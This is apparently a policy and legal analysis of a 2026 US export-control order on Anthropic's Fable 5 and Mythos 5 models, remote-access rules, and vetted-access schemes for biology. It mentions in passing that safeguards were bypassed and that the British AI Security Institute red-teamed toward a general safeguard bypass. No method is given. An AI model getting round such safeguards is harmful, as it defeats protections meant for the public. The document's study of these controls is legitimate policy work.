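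Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. On 12 June it complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

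Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical point, because it named the models it compared and anyone with access to them can repeat the comparison. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also noted that existing models already had the abilities described in Amazon's report. If so, the order removed one source of help but left others available, including a Chinese one. But officials were also worried about what users might find next. A bypass that produces something harmless can be an early sign of one that produces something dangerous, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. It is still unclear whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request to fix the problem before the order.

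### The two legal grounds

The letter became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it. Commerce had relied on two provisions, and neither was an obvious fit.

One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An advanced AI model is easy to describe as an emerging technology, and a letter suits an interim control because it takes effect at once. But the act also sets out a process for identifying such technologies, with consultation between departments and public notice, and members of Congress later asked whether Commerce had followed it. The process gives companies very little protection if the department can skip it whenever it calls a control interim.

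Another difficulty is that "technology", as a legal term, means know-how about some other item. In a note on Mondaq (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown points out that Commerce did not identify any item that the two models were needed for, and that it had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce could perhaps have named hacking software that it already controls, but then it would have had to show how the models helped to develop or use that software.

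The other provision was 15 CFR 744.22(b), which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had a factual basis, given that the models were reportedly very good at finding vulnerabilities, an ability that a foreign intelligence service would presumably want.

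Commerce used a rule about a few countries' intelligence services to restrict every foreign person. Its best defence would be that sensitive items often reach a hostile service through a third country, and that online customers can easily lie about their location. This is a fair reason to restrict anonymous or suspicious accounts in friendly countries, but a poor one to cut off a British government laboratory. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the order unprecedented, although the tool was familiar.

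Commerce might have a stronger case against a model if its concern were the model's biological knowledge. The catch-all rule on chemical and biological weapons applies to every country, so a worldwide order would not conflict with a list of named countries. Commerce could also try to use the rule that restricts US persons from supporting a weapons programme. That rule does not require an export, and BIS applied it to cloud services in its 2009 opinion. Commerce would still have to explain why a risk from a handful of users justified requiring a licence for millions.

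### Is access a release?

Both provisions Commerce cited control exports and transfers, so the order also depended on whether letting someone use a model counts as an export or transfer. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States and releasing them to a foreign national. Using the models involved neither in the ordinary sense, because customers typed questions and received answers while the weights stayed on Anthropic's or its cloud providers' servers.

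A release has to reveal the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review therefore considers it a stretch to call remote use a release of the model.

It also compares the model to object code. An American company doesn't need a deemed-export licence to let a foreign employee run object code, and someone who queries a model probably learns even less about its weights than someone who runs a compiled program learns about its source code.

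The comparison is imperfect because BIS's short-lived control on model weights classed them as technology, which the exclusion for object code does not cover. The exclusion also applies only inside the United States. But for a customer in São Paulo, Commerce would have to address its own 2014 opinion, which found that using a program on an American server does not export the program. Commerce would therefore have to explain why a model differs from other software, both for users in the United States and for users abroad.

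#### The distillation argument

Commerce's most promising explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek, have copied its models' abilities this way. The argument is that if access lets a competitor extract much of what makes a model valuable, giving access is much like handing over the model.

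Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with a lot of effort, yet the law does not treat sharing object code as a deemed export. A company has not released something merely because someone could extract it.

That reply is convincing for an ordinary user, who asks too few questions to distil anything from the answers. It is less convincing for someone who runs thousands of accounts and asks millions of questions, because that person is actually extracting the model's abilities. Even then, the rival gets a new model with some of the same abilities, not a copy of the original weights. Distillation might therefore justify a licence for bulk access, or a duty to detect and block it, but it does not explain why a Canadian programmer needed a licence to ask a single question.

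#### Employees, answers and other laws

The order had a much stronger legal basis for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Some of them can work directly with the weights, and if the weights are controlled, showing them to someone probably counts as releasing them. Rozenshtein also thinks weights fit export law better than any other part of a model. But he warned that controlling them could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. In the second letter, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, although the legal case for covering them was stronger than for ordinary foreign customers of Fable 5, who had to wait four more days.

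Commerce could instead have treated the models' answers as technology, as Rozenshtein suggests. Users receive the answers, so nobody would need to argue about whether they had received the models. The 2014 opinion left this approach open. But the letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and most of the answers it blocked did not yet exist. Blocking them in advance looks a lot like controlling potential access, which BIS had said was not a release. An order limited to particular dangerous answers would have been easier to defend, though Anthropic would have had to identify those answers as users requested them.

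One weak argument for Anthropic is that Fable 5 fell under the exclusion for published software. Harvard Law Review suggests the company might have relied on this because so many people could use the model. However, people must be free to pass on published software, and Fable 5's users never had a copy of the model.

The government could also have considered sanctions instead of export controls. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, under a statute that covers a wider range of transactions than export control law does. But that statute exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter.

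The claim that every foreign user's access was an export was probably wrong under the rules as they stood. It was still arguable, because BIS wrote its opinions about ordinary software and computing power, years before anyone sold access to a model like Fable 5. A regulator can change its position, but that is harder to justify in an unpublished letter to one company while the old opinions remain on BIS's website for everyone else to rely on.

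### The lawsuit and Congress

Anthropic complied with the order and did not take part in the lawsuit challenging it. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, brought the suit. It built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, describing the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

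Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also cited the protection for informational materials. The suit could have led to the first court ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export. But Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted, and the press has reported no ruling since. Legion could still argue that a judge should decide the question because Commerce might issue a similar order.

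Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis for the finding about military intelligence, and whether the department had tested other companies' models by the same standard. They also asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic and whether they had given the company a chance to fix it. Finally, they asked about the criteria for lifting the restrictions and whether other developers would receive similar letters.

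The decisions that followed left these questions largely unanswered in public. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate, but Axios reported that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had satisfied the department. Other developers of powerful models would not have learned from this how to avoid an order. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, criticised the episode as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

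#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS clear power over remote use. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The bill's supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

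The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as posted on Bill Sponsor, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. The bill does not mention AI models, but a model's weights on an American server could well be such an item. The definition would cover a customer in São Paulo, and apparently also a Brazilian in Boston who uses a model running in Virginia.

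Under this bill, Commerce could restrict access to a model without treating that access as a release. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about any planned rules, including the risk they address and their effect on the economy, but would not need the committees' approval. The bill would remove the doubt about legal authority, but its standard, "could pose a serious risk", is easy to meet, so the bill would not prevent another sudden, unexplained order.

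Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. That inference is reasonable, particularly since BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, but it is not proof. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and a vote in one chamber does not change the law.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress enacts it. A narrower measure, the AI Overwatch Act, has better prospects. In early December congressional leaders agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely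 using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Both chambers still have to pass the final defence bill.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors without waiting for Congress to act. The rule, which also removed the old control on model weights, took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

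Exporters must now get a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that they know will provide such a company with more than a set amount of computing power. BIS measures this by adding up the "total processing performance" scores of all the chips involved, and the threshold is 12 million. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Customers cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several data centres that operate as one. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, calls the threshold notably low because the abandoned 2025 rules would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

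The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Malaysia later starts renting that much power to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

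The customer checks are much more specific than the general advice about red flags, since exporters have to obtain records of how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them. National Law Review (2026) describes a data centre's failure to provide enough information as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. WilmerHale reads the rule more strictly, as presuming from such a failure that the exporter knows of a violation. Under both readings, an exporter who gets no answer should not ship the chips.

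BIS also began requiring a licence to send certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. This requirement applies whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

#### Why the rule covers chips and not models

The June order and the November rule both restrict what people do over a network, but the rule has a much clearer connection to export control. A chip is a physical item on the control list, and when someone ships it abroad, BIS can attach conditions to the shipment, including conditions on who may use the chip remotely. BIS had done something similar before. The 2009 opinion mentions an older licence exception for computers that barred nationals of five countries from using them remotely, although BIS decided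 the restriction was impractical when a cloud service drew on many machines at once.

Some legal doubts remain. WilmerHale points out that BIS appears to be regulating the service that a foreign data centre provides, as well as the original export, although it told companies in 2009 that the EAR did not cover such services. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the rule, which the firm takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

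The rule does not stop a person in China from asking an American model questions. If the model runs in the United States, no chip has gone abroad, and even a busy customer uses far less computing power than the threshold. A foreign data centre could come under the rule if it ran a model for a Chinese company on a very large scale, but the rule depends on the amount of computing power, regardless of what information the model can provide.

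For the same reason, the rule does little about small models trained on biological data. The imaginary biological model with 7 billion parameters needed about 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train. Suppose a Chinese company rents 759 H100s, just under the threshold, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The training would take:

(1.3 × 10^23) ÷ (759 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 430,000 seconds, or about five days

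At the same rate, training a model with 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The threshold is a serious obstacle to a company that wants to train one of the largest models on rented chips, but a company could train a small, specialised biological model in under a week without crossing it.

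## Approved customers for AI models: existing schemes and the argument from analogy

AI companies already decide which scientists may use a model's full biological abilities, although no export rule requires them to. An organisation applies, explains its work, and receives help that the company withholds from the public. The US government has also begun to influence who gets early access to the most powerful models, through a process it has not published.

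### Anthropic's limits on biology

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it widened its filters from questions about biological weapons to most questions about biology and chemistry, and sent these to an older, weaker model. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research that a narrow filter would miss, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. Filters across all subjects affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but biologists lost much of what the new model offered. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers.

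Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a more precise filter that August, which cut switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients, students and doctors could then use Fable 5 for most ordinary questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional drug developers could not rely on Fable 5. Anthropic explained that harmless and harmful work can look the same. For example, a company making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The filter therefore blocks requests that could serve either purpose, plus a margin of requests that are very probably harmless.

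Anthropic gives scientists it has vetted a less restricted version of its model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, are the same model with different safeguards. Members of the company's Life Sciences Verification Program can use Mythos 5.1 with biology filters meant for professional research, while its other filters stay on. Anthropic built the programme with the US government, though the announcement does not describe what officials do. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, is also limited to vetted organisations.

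### OpenAI's programmes for life scientists

OpenAI runs two schemes. Organisations that want to use its general models for biology apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Those that need more specialised help apply for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to US business customers in April, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

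OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. "Discovery" covers everyday work, such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and comes with stricter monitoring. "Research" covers more advanced biology and includes the newest model. Discovery customers have to pass a further review to move up to Research. At both levels, the organisation applies, and its administrators then choose which staff can use the model.

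OpenAI looks mainly at the customer's purpose and internal controls, not its country. A vaccine maker in São Paulo can therefore apply to OpenAI for a model that helps troubleshoot laboratory work, although an American manufacturer would still need a BIS licence to send the same company a fermenter design.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's first letter to Anthropic. Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and to choose those partners together with officials. The order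 does not authorise compulsory licences for releasing models.

The order's test for a covered model does not include biological or chemical abilities, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens but little skill at hacking might not qualify. Officials may have widened the test in the detailed framework that followed, but they have not published the framework. They reportedly finished it in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

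Official influence goes further than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a general release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for their lists of early cybersecurity partners. The White House maintained that the companies took part voluntarily.

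The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls this licensing in all but name, because the June order to Anthropic showed other developers what could happen if they refused. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. A request is still legally different from a licence requirement. Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed compulsory licensing without a statute authorising it, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. But few companies would want to test that after watching a competitor lose access to its customers for more than two weeks.

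### Britain's access to unreleased models

In September 2026 the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a summary of Politico's original report, quotes an American official describing this as standing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

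The institute had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1. According to press reports on 11 October, the administration then reversed its request, which allowed American developers to give the institute early access again.

The official said the government wanted time to secure US systems before partners received the models. That is a sensible reason for a short delay if a model can find software weaknesses, because engineers can repair them. But it doesn't support delaying tests of a model's biological abilities, because fixing software does not protect the public from a new pathogen.

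Withholding models also has a drawback for safety. In a brief test of Fable 5 before its release, the British institute made progress towards a general way to bypass the model's safeguards, which other outside testers had not managed. Ordinary export rules would not have singled Britain out, because it belongs to the Australia Group.

### How these schemes differ from a weapons licence

| | BIS export licence | Company programmes | Federal framework |
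|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Control lists, country chart and licensing policies | General requirements only | None |
| Identity checks | Exporter names the recipients and screens them against official lists | Applicant proves identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Unpublished |
| Appeal | 45 days to appeal a refusal | Inquiry to the company | No enforceable rights under the order |
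| Onward transfer | Recipient may need a new licence | Contract limits access to approved staff | Unpublished |
| Penalties | Fines and prison | Loss of access and contract claims | None in the order for declining to take part |

The companies' published criteria are vague. OpenAI asks for a research purpose that fits the applicant's mission, along with good governance and security. A university can guess that it qualifies, but it has no equivalent of the country chart that exporters can check.

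The AI companies' identity checks are more personal than those under most export controls. When Anthropic verifies an individual, an outside company collects a government identity document and a selfie. This confirms who someone is but gives little indication of what they will do. The companies also lack the FBI's power to search criminal and intelligence records. OpenAI partly makes up for this by requiring customers to have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees access.

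A scientist rejected by OpenAI can ask about the decision, but the company's published terms offer no independent review. OpenAI can suspend an approved customer at its "sole discretion", without a refund. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that AI firms are becoming gatekeepers although their commercial interests may conflict with public ones. The rejected scientist can apply to a competitor, which makes the lack of an appeal less serious for her but also weakens the control on access. The companies have not announced any rule for refused buyers like the Australia Group's "no undercut" rule.

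The companies have an advantage over BIS in controlling onward transfer. OpenAI forbids approved customers to share their credentials or to offer the model to outsiders through their own products. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme has a similar default, and customers must apply separately for external use. Because the companies keep the models, they can enforce these limits by closing an account, but they cannot recover answers a customer has already copied into an email.

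Anthropic can warn a customer, slow its use, suspend it or cut it off. OpenAI requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to cover certain claims by third parties. Losing an account is a serious penalty for a drug company, but none of these measures would deter someone who plans a biological attack and needs the model only once. They mainly encourage honest organisations to supervise their staff.

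### The argument from analogy

Someone who wants governments to license the customers of AI models can argue from the example of weapons know-how. The argument has six premises:

1. Licensing know-how reduces misuse.
2. AI models supply comparable know-how.
3. Governments or companies can withhold access.
4. Officials can define what they are controlling.
5. Suppliers can verify their customers.
6. The costs are acceptable.

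#### Licensing know-how reduces misuse

No study has isolated the effect of licensing on weapons programmes, so a critic can fairly say that the analogy relies on a system whose benefits are uncertain.

A supporter of licensing can reply that refusing sustained help, such as technicians who stay until a plant works, probably slowed some programmes. A model that answers questions for months and corrects a user's mistakes is more like a technician than a single drawing. The analogy is therefore reasonable for long, detailed assistance, but it offers little support for licensing individual answers.

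#### AI models supply comparable know-how

In the largest laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage in completing the core tasks. Withholding a model may achieve little if it cannot replace in-person laboratory teaching.

But the models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities the user could not get elsewhere. In one test, its Mythos-class models, without training for the task, did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

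This is still work at a computer, and outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next risk level in its own safety policy. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports some scepticism about the company's account of cases in which people could have used its systems towards developing biological weapons. An AI company can gain attention by describing its product as dangerously capable. But Anthropic gave up business from biologists when it restricted Fable 5, which suggests it takes the risk seriously. The premise is probably true for some trained users, but it remains unproven for complete beginners.

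#### Governments or companies can withhold access

Foreign availability means that a buyer can get a comparable item from suppliers outside the controlling government's reach. When this is the case, a licence requirement costs domestic companies sales without keeping the item from anyone. US officials already consider foreign availability in nuclear licensing.

Open-weight models make the problem worse because anyone can download them. The developer cannot turn away a suspicious customer the way a foreign company that sells fermenters can.

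The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, estimated in May 2026 that China's open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. According to National Law Review, the Center judged in July that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. These estimates measure general ability, so the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

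If open-weight models still trail the leading closed models by six to eight months, one should match Fable 5, released in June 2026, between December 2026 and February 2027. Anthropic's biology filters on Fable 5 would then withhold little that a determined user couldn't get from the open-weight model. Anthropic's limits on newer models would still matter, but each would lose most of its value once open-weight models caught up.

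The best reply is that a delay can save lives if people use the time to improve their defences. But six months may be too short, because the new American policy on screening DNA orders takes about eleven months to come fully into effect. A temporary limit on models is much more useful if defensive measures are ready to start when the models appear.

Governments dealt with foreign availability in nuclear trade by forming a group of suppliers. AI has fewer important suppliers. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the computing power used to develop frontier models, so their governments could restrict most of the supply if they agreed. But China has not cited biological weapons as a reason for its draft controls on models, and an agreement could not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

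#### Officials can define what they are controlling

General-purpose weights are much harder to define than a chemical reactor. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two ways a government could decide that a model needs controlling.

Under a capability test, officials control any model with a sensitive ability, even if the same ability is available elsewhere. Hoefer takes the case for this test seriously, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and officials who wait for proof that it is new may act too late. The test is also easier to administer, since officials need to examine only one model. But nearly every advanced model has some ability that a cautious official could call sensitive.

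Under an added-risk test, officials control a model only if it lets an adversary do materially more than existing tools allow. This keeps controls rare and avoids burdening American companies over abilities already found in models that anyone can download. But officials need to know what every other model can do, and Hoefer doubts that the responsible agencies have the expertise. Anthropic made an added-risk argument when it defended Fable 5 in June.

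Suppose an American company develops a model that helps with virology exactly as well as an open-weight model from China. Officials would control it under a test of what the model can do, but not under a test of how much risk it adds. The added-risk test gives the better answer here, because attackers could use the Chinese model instead. But it could also reward carelessness, because once one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, every competitor can argue that its own model adds no risk. A government that uses this test therefore has to examine models before release, while no comparable model is available to attackers.

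The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates models before release, including with their safeguards removed. But according to Hoefer, the government has no published standard that links test results to restrictions. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep their most sensitive tests secret but publish a simpler measure of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

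A supplier can also answer the objection about general-purpose weights by leaving the model unrestricted for most purposes and controlling only certain requests, as Anthropic does. Anthropic rewrote its biology filter within weeks, much faster than the Australia Group can change its lists. That speed would be valuable in a public system too. But Anthropic sets the filter's detailed rules itself, and a legislature could hardly enforce a boundary that one company moves whenever it retrains its software.

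#### Suppliers can verify their customers

A state weapons programme can set up a plausible laboratory, publish harmless papers and hire real scientists. Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes. AI companies face the same difficulty as the fermenter company's export manager when they first assess an applicant. Approved laboratories can also employ a dangerous insider.

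The best reply is that an AI company can keep monitoring customers after it approves them. It can compare a customer's questions with the stated project and notice if, for example, a cancer laboratory begins to ask about something unrelated. An exporter who has taught a customer a process usually learns nothing about what the customer does next.

Privacy may limit this advantage. Drug companies do not want suppliers to read their unpublished research, so Anthropic is introducing a system that stores enterprise data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated checks continue, but by default the customer's own staff carry out any human review. That may work well against a rogue employee, but not if the organisation itself is misusing the model. Verification can probably stop impostors and careless applicants, but it is much less likely to stop a government that controls a genuine research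 institute.

#### The costs are acceptable

Restricting AI models to approved customers has already delayed many biologists' access to the stronger ones, which may hold back medicines as well as weapons. Anthropic promised in June that some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. By August it had enrolled the first participants, but most professional biologists and chemists were still limited to its weaker models. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, a Dutch vaccine maker could not use it, though the same company could receive a controlled fermenter design without a licence.

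Restricting access also has a diplomatic downside. At the G7 summit in June, French President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage American AI companies and the economies that depend on them. Foreign customers who fear losing access can choose Chinese models, which are cheaper and harder for anyone to withdraw. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, though price probably explains much of their share.

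Supporters can reply that a biological attack could kill far more people than these delays harm, and that better filters reduce the harm from delays. A blocked user of Fable 5 still gets an answer from a weaker but capable model. The 85% reduction in unnecessary switches also shows that the first filter was much broader than it needed to be.

This reply is convincing for a narrow limit on dangerous biology with quick approval for genuine laboratories, but not for an order like the one in June, which cut off programmers and teachers along with everyone else. The acceptable burden also depends on foreign availability, since even a light restriction may not be worthwhile once an attacker can download an equivalent model.

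### Licensing customers at home

Even if all six premises were true, export licensing would do little to prevent domestic misuse. When an American in Ohio asks an American company's model for help with a weapon, no export takes place, and neither criminal law nor the rule on US persons requires the company to check him before the model responds.

AI companies already use filters to restrict biological help. Congress could build on this by requiring providers to reserve a defined class of that help for registered organisations. The closest existing scheme is the select agent programme, which requires laboratories to register and includes FBI checks. A similar register for AI could hold every provider to the same standard, so that an applicant refused by one company could not try the next. It could also give refused applicants a proper appeal.

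Domestic licensing would avoid the problem that forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5, because providers would not have to determine each user's citizenship. They would answer ordinary questions from everyone and ask for registration only when someone wanted restricted help. Foreign laboratories could apply to the same register, perhaps with extra checks on those in countries of particular concern.

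The main objection to a domestic licence is that it would restrict what citizens can learn, whereas the select agent rules restrict only what they can possess. A law requiring scientists to register before a model could discuss a listed pathogen with them would probably face a serious First Amendment challenge. Congress could reduce that risk by defining the restricted help narrowly, exempting published papers, and requiring prompt decisions that a judge could review. The Center for American Progress wants similar protections, including disclosure and possible congressional override, for any power to restrict a whole model.

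A register would also need staff who understand both biology and AI, and it could cause delays if too many ordinary laboratories had to apply. A sensible register would begin with the few kinds of work that the companies already reserve for vetted scientists, and would remove a restriction once freely available models can do the same work. Open-weight models limit what even a well-run register could achieve. The man in Ohio could download a Chinese model instead, and neither an export licence nor a domestic one would make its developer check who he is.
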